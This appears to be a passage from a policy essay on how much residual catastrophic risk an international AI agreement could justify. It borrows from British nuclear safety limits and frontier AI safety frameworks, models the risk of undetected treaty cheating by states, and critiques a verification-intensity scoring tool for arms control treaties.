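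That is 200 times stricter than the British limit for the public. It is a goal, not a legal requirement, but it has influenced regulation, including the analyses the NRC uses to decide whether owners must improve existing plants.

### What AI lacks

These frameworks work partly because regulators have data on accidents. HSE can compare its limits with the deaths recorded each year. Reactor disasters are too rare for that, but engineers can estimate their likelihood from the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts. AI has no record of catastrophes and no comparable set of parts with known failure rates.

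Experts from the nuclear, aviation and AI industries discussed this difference at the AI Action Summit, according to the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. Some warned that AI systems change too quickly and have too many uses for precise risk estimates. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it. That is a good reason to start discussing thresholds for AI now. But a reactor does the same job for decades, while people can use a general-purpose model for tasks its developer never tested.

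The frameworks also depend on a regulator with real power. HSE could refuse to license a nuclear plant, and it said it would not license the type of reactor used at Chernobyl. The law stopped the commission above it from interfering in individual cases. No international body could refuse a licence to an American or Chinese AI project.

People exposed to industrial risks usually get something in return, such as jobs or electricity. This is partly true of AI, which already benefits many people. But the gains from winning an AI race would go mainly to one country, while a catastrophe could reach every country.

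If we apply the British numbers anyway, an agreement could greatly reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe and still leave it above HSE's limit for the public. Suppose such a catastrophe would kill everyone and has a 10% chance of happening within 30 years. Each person's yearly risk is then about 1 in 285, which is 35 times the limit. An agreement that reduced the 30-year risk to 2% would lower the yearly risk to about 1 in 1,500, still nearly seven times the limit. To meet the limit, the 30-year risk would have to be about 0.3% or less.

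An agreement can therefore be much better than none and still leave a risk that regulators would refuse in any other industry. HSE does allow exceptions, such as letting emergency crews work briefly in otherwise intolerable conditions to save lives. Governments could defend an AI agreement in the same way, but only if they treated the remaining risk as temporary and kept reducing it.

### Risk thresholds for advanced AI

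In 2024, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung proposed a way to bring such limits into AI regulation. A regulator or developer would decide how much risk is tolerable, then model the steps by which an AI system could cause harm. They would use this risk model to identify which capabilities would push the risk above the limit and which safeguards would keep it below. Those capabilities would become the thresholds that trigger the safeguards.

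Companies have mostly started from capabilities instead. At the Seoul AI summit in 2024, 16 developers made safety commitments, and companies have since published frameworks listing the capabilities that would require safeguards. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) finds that these capability thresholds are still largely qualitative. For example, a model might cross one by giving "meaningful uplift" to someone making a biological weapon, but the phrase does not specify how much help is meaningful.

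Some companies put a number on the harm. For example, xAI focuses on requests that pose a "non-trivial risk" of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) still gives the company a score of 0% for a fully quantitative risk tolerance, because it never defines "non-trivial", which could mean a probability of 1 in 100 or 1 in a million.

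*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) contrasts this with American aviation, where the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. A capability shows that harm is possible, but the likelihood of that harm also depends on who has access to the model and what they want to do with it.

Many developers also judge a new model by its "marginal risk", meaning the risk it adds to a baseline, such as a competitor's model. But the baseline rises as riskier models are released. If every new model is allowed to be 10% riskier than the best existing one, ten successive releases can raise the risk to 2.6 times its original level, even though each one passed the test.

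*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that other industries offer no standard method to copy. Those industries often adopted strict rules only after disasters. CFG's *Establishing AI risk thresholds* gives the example of federally owned dams in the United States, which got safety rules in 1978 after several had failed. CFG wants strict thresholds for advanced AI before anything comparable happens.

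*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that because society has not settled how much AI risk it will tolerate, the supposed need to win an arms race has been used to justify lower safety thresholds. An international agreement could weaken the pressure to lower those thresholds, but its negotiators would still have no accepted level of risk to aim for. They could defend the remaining risk on four grounds: that the agreement lowers expected harm, that it guards against irreversible harm, that the people and states who bear the risk consent to it and share it fairly, or that a fair procedure produced the decision.

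### Lower expected harm

Take an agreement between two countries, with invented numbers. Without it, the risk of a catastrophe is 10%. If both sides keep it, the risk is 2%. If one side cheats undetected, the risk is 15%, which is worse than having no agreement because the other side has slowed down and is unprepared. With c as the chance of undetected cheating, the total risk under the agreement is

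(1 − c) × 2% + c × 15%.

This is below 10% as long as c is below about 62%, so even a regime that would probably fail could be worth having. But if undetected cheating raised the risk to 60%, the limit for c would fall to about 14%. The next table shows how the limit changes with the other inputs.

| Risk without an agreement | Risk if both keep it | Risk if one cheats undetected | The agreement is better if the chance of undetected cheating is below |
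|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 15% | 62% |
| 10% | 2% | 60% | 14% |
| 5% | 2% | 15% | 23% |
| 10% | 8% | 15% | 29% |
| 10% | 2% | 9% | Any chance |

People disagree about every input. Estimates of the risk without an agreement range from negligible to far above 10%, with MIRI's at the high end. If everyone kept the agreement, the remaining risk would depend on what the rules leave out, including smaller models and other countries' projects. The harm from undetected cheating depends on whether a secret lead would be decisive, and MIRI and Daley make opposite assumptions about that.

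The chance of undetected cheating is just as uncertain. Scher and Thiergart assume that a state might spend billions of dollars on evading verification. *How to Catch a GPU* finds that the eight proposals it compares give more attention to monitored facilities than to hidden chips or the supply of new ones. It also says that more actors will be able to break the rules as dangerous models need less computing. If there is one potential violator, with a 5% chance of cheating undetected, the risk is well below the 14% limit. If there are five, each with the same independent chance, the probability that at least one succeeds is 23%, which exceeds the limit.

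Better monitoring catches more attempts to cheat and discourages others. Suppose the risk is 10% without an agreement and 2% if both sides comply. Suppose also that there is a 50% chance that one side tries to cheat, and that a detected attempt ends the agreement and returns the risk to 10%. If undetected cheating raises the risk to 15%, the agreement is safer than having none even if monitors never catch anyone. If it raises the risk to 60%, monitors have to catch more than 84% of attempts for the agreement to be safer. But if fear of detection reduced the chance of an attempt to 20%, they would only have to catch more than 36%.

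Ziosi and colleagues warn that cost-benefit analysis works poorly when uncertainty is high and many harms are hard to quantify. They mention an alternative from disaster planning, which tests each option against many plausible futures. If the chance of undetected cheating is 20%, the agreement passes in every row of the table except the one where undetected cheating brings a 60% risk. Negotiators could then focus on reducing the harm from a missed violation, for example by letting both countries continue research on defences.

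The comparison also leaves out other drawbacks of an agreement, such as exposed secrets and delayed medical advances. Another limit is that it measures success against a race that may become more dangerous. If the risk without an agreement rose from 10% to 30%, an agreement with a 20% risk would look like an improvement, although it would be twice as dangerous as the original race.

### Precaution against irreversible harm

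The precautionary principle offers some guidance when nobody can estimate the risk well. HSE uses the 1992 United Nations definition, which says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. HSE applies the principle when there is good reason to believe serious harm might occur and the evidence is too uncertain for a normal risk assessment. A sound theoretical explanation can be reason enough, so a regulator can apply the principle before anyone has been harmed.

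Regulators then plan around credible scenarios, which range from the most likely bad outcome to the worst possible one. For example, they might treat a chemical as a cause of cancer before scientists know whether it is. Regulators taking a similar approach to AI would assume that any missed violation is dangerous, so they would use the 14% limit instead of the 62% one.

The principle supports making an agreement before anyone can prove that AI is catastrophically dangerous. It helps less in deciding whether a particular agreement is good enough. A government might reject an agreement because a single missed violation could cause irreversible harm, as MIRI fears, but continuing the race without it could end just as badly. Enforcing a strict agreement could also start a war. Because every option could cause irreversible harm, governments still have to compare the probabilities.

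Precaution is more useful inside an agreement, where some mistakes are easier to undo than others. The parties can raise a compute threshold that turns out to be too low, but they can't recall a dangerous model that someone has already copied. When in doubt, they should therefore start with the stricter limit and relax it later. This is only a presumption, because delay can also do irreversible harm. For example, people could die while waiting for a treatment that AI would have helped to discover.

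### Consent and fair distribution

HSE observes that people do not take on major industrial risks voluntarily, and that regulation can shift a risk from one group to another or onto a later generation. A dam endangers the people living near it, while many who benefit live further away.

The United States and China have roughly a fifth of the world's population. If they alone decided which risks an AI agreement could tolerate, the other four fifths would have to live with a decision they had no part in.

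Requiring every other country's consent to a US–China agreement could leave people worse off, because a single refusal would keep the present race going. Nobody asked those countries for permission to start the race. The two governments don't need unanimous consent to justify reducing a danger they create, provided the danger also becomes smaller for the other countries.

European transport regulation requires that a new system introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art, and this rule could serve as a minimum. The negotiators should apply it to each group of countries separately, because average risk can fall even when risk rises for some groups. Suppose an agreement lowers the risk of a major AI-enabled attack from 10% to 2% in the United States and China, but companies move their riskiest work abroad and raise it from 10% to 11% everywhere else. The average person's risk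 falls to 9.2%, but four fifths of humanity face a higher risk than before.

Fairness to other states also affects whether the agreement works, because they host data centres and some could host a hidden one. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a state that shares sensitive information or resources under an agreement has to find the risk of misuse tolerable compared with the benefits. A country that opened its data centres to American and Chinese inspectors would expect something in return, such as access to computing, safety research and incident warnings, or a vote on the rules. If it got nothing, it could reasonably refuse, which would make undetected cheating easier.

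Even if every government agreed to a level of risk, many citizens would have had no say because their governments do not answer to them, and future generations cannot be asked. Consent is therefore more useful for deciding who has a claim to be heard or compensated than for deciding what percentage of risk is acceptable.

### A fair procedure

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) treated the process for deciding what risk is tolerable as part of the justification for that risk. It wrote that such judgements are "not matters for experts alone" and belong to the people who bear the risk. HSE invited comments on its 1988 document and published all of them, and a public inquiry into another nuclear station then examined the document closely. HSE assessed the safeguards but left Parliament to weigh the benefits of nuclear power against the risks.

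Specialists want something similar for AI. In the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), the 166 participating experts generally agreed that multiple stakeholders should set the thresholds. Participants in the OECD discussion added that a precise probability can hide the value judgement behind it. For example, a limit of "one in a million" depends on someone's decision that one death in a million is acceptable, even though it sounds like a measurement.

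Evidence may rule out some standards without showing which of the rest is right, as in the test ban talks. A fair procedure can then justify choosing one of the remaining standards, because people who lose a fair vote have a reason to accept the result. The procedure cannot replace accurate estimates of the chance of finding a hidden data centre, since a vote does not change that chance.

No world parliament exists to make this decision, but the negotiating governments could publish the assumptions behind their standard, let other states respond before it took effect, and set dates for reviewing it. Such openness is harder for verification than it was for HSE, because publishing a safety report does not change how a reactor fails, whereas a government that learned which check was weakest could plan a violation to exploit it. The parties could publish the overall detection probability and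 let a panel of experts from several countries examine the details in confidence.

### Why verification intensity is not success

It would be easier to judge agreements by how thoroughly they provide for checking. A tool from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University, which grew out of a research sprint in April 2026, does this for 31 arms control agreements. *Trust but Quantify*, by Wan, Miars and colleagues, describes how the tool scores each agreement from 0 to 100 on six features. The number of verification mechanisms and the depth of inspectors' access are each weighted 2.0. Automatic inspections, which a state cannot delay or refuse, and coverage of the different phases of a weapon's life are each weighted 1.5. The independence of inspectors and the provisions for national technical means have lower weights. Users can change all six weights.

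The scores reveal little about how the agreements turned out.

| Agreement | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| START | 58.69 | Inspections continued until December 2009 |
| New START | 56.84 | Inspections stopped during the pandemic and never resumed |
| INF Treaty | 53.74 | Both sides destroyed their declared missiles, but the treaty ended after Russia deployed a new one |
| Iran deal | 48.82 | Iran complied until the United States left, then gradually stopped |
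| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.82 | The Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme |
| Seabed Treaty | 13.82 | Few states have had much reason to put nuclear weapons on the ocean floor |

The biological convention had both a low score and a serious violation, so intensity has some relevance. But the Seabed Treaty needed little checking because cheating offered little benefit, and strong provisions could not keep the Iran deal or New START in force. The score measures a treaty's design, not how likely inspectors are to find a violation, whether anyone will respond, or how long the parties will stay.

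The weights are also open to dispute. National technical means have a relatively low weight, yet the United States found both the Krasnoyarsk radar and Russia's 9M729 missile without inspectors. If the two lighter features each had a weight of 1.0, a treaty with full marks for only mechanisms and access would score 44 in a simple weighted average. A treaty with full marks for only independence, national technical means and automatic inspections would score 39. Equal weights would reverse the ranking, with scores of 33 and 50.

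Wan and colleagues mainly use the scores to test whether governments design stronger verification for more dangerous weapons. They find that agreements on high-risk weapons score about 14 points higher on average, but that politics explains the exceptions better than danger does. The United States and the Soviet Union could demand equally strict inspections of each other, while agreements among many states tend to have weaker inspections. A US–China AI agreement might therefore have stricter verification than a global one, but it would leave out the other countries that bear the risk.

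For AI, they think reporting duties and inspections triggered by particular events are more feasible than deep access to models and training data. Yet they find that depth of access and the rules for triggering inspections matter most when political conditions make cheating likely. The AI verification they consider most realistic would therefore lack deep access, one of the two features that matter most under those conditions.

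The tool could still help negotiators compare drafts and notice missing features. They should not treat a higher score as a reason to tolerate more risk, because a draft AI treaty could gain points by adding another type of inspection at declared data centres without making hidden ones easier to find.
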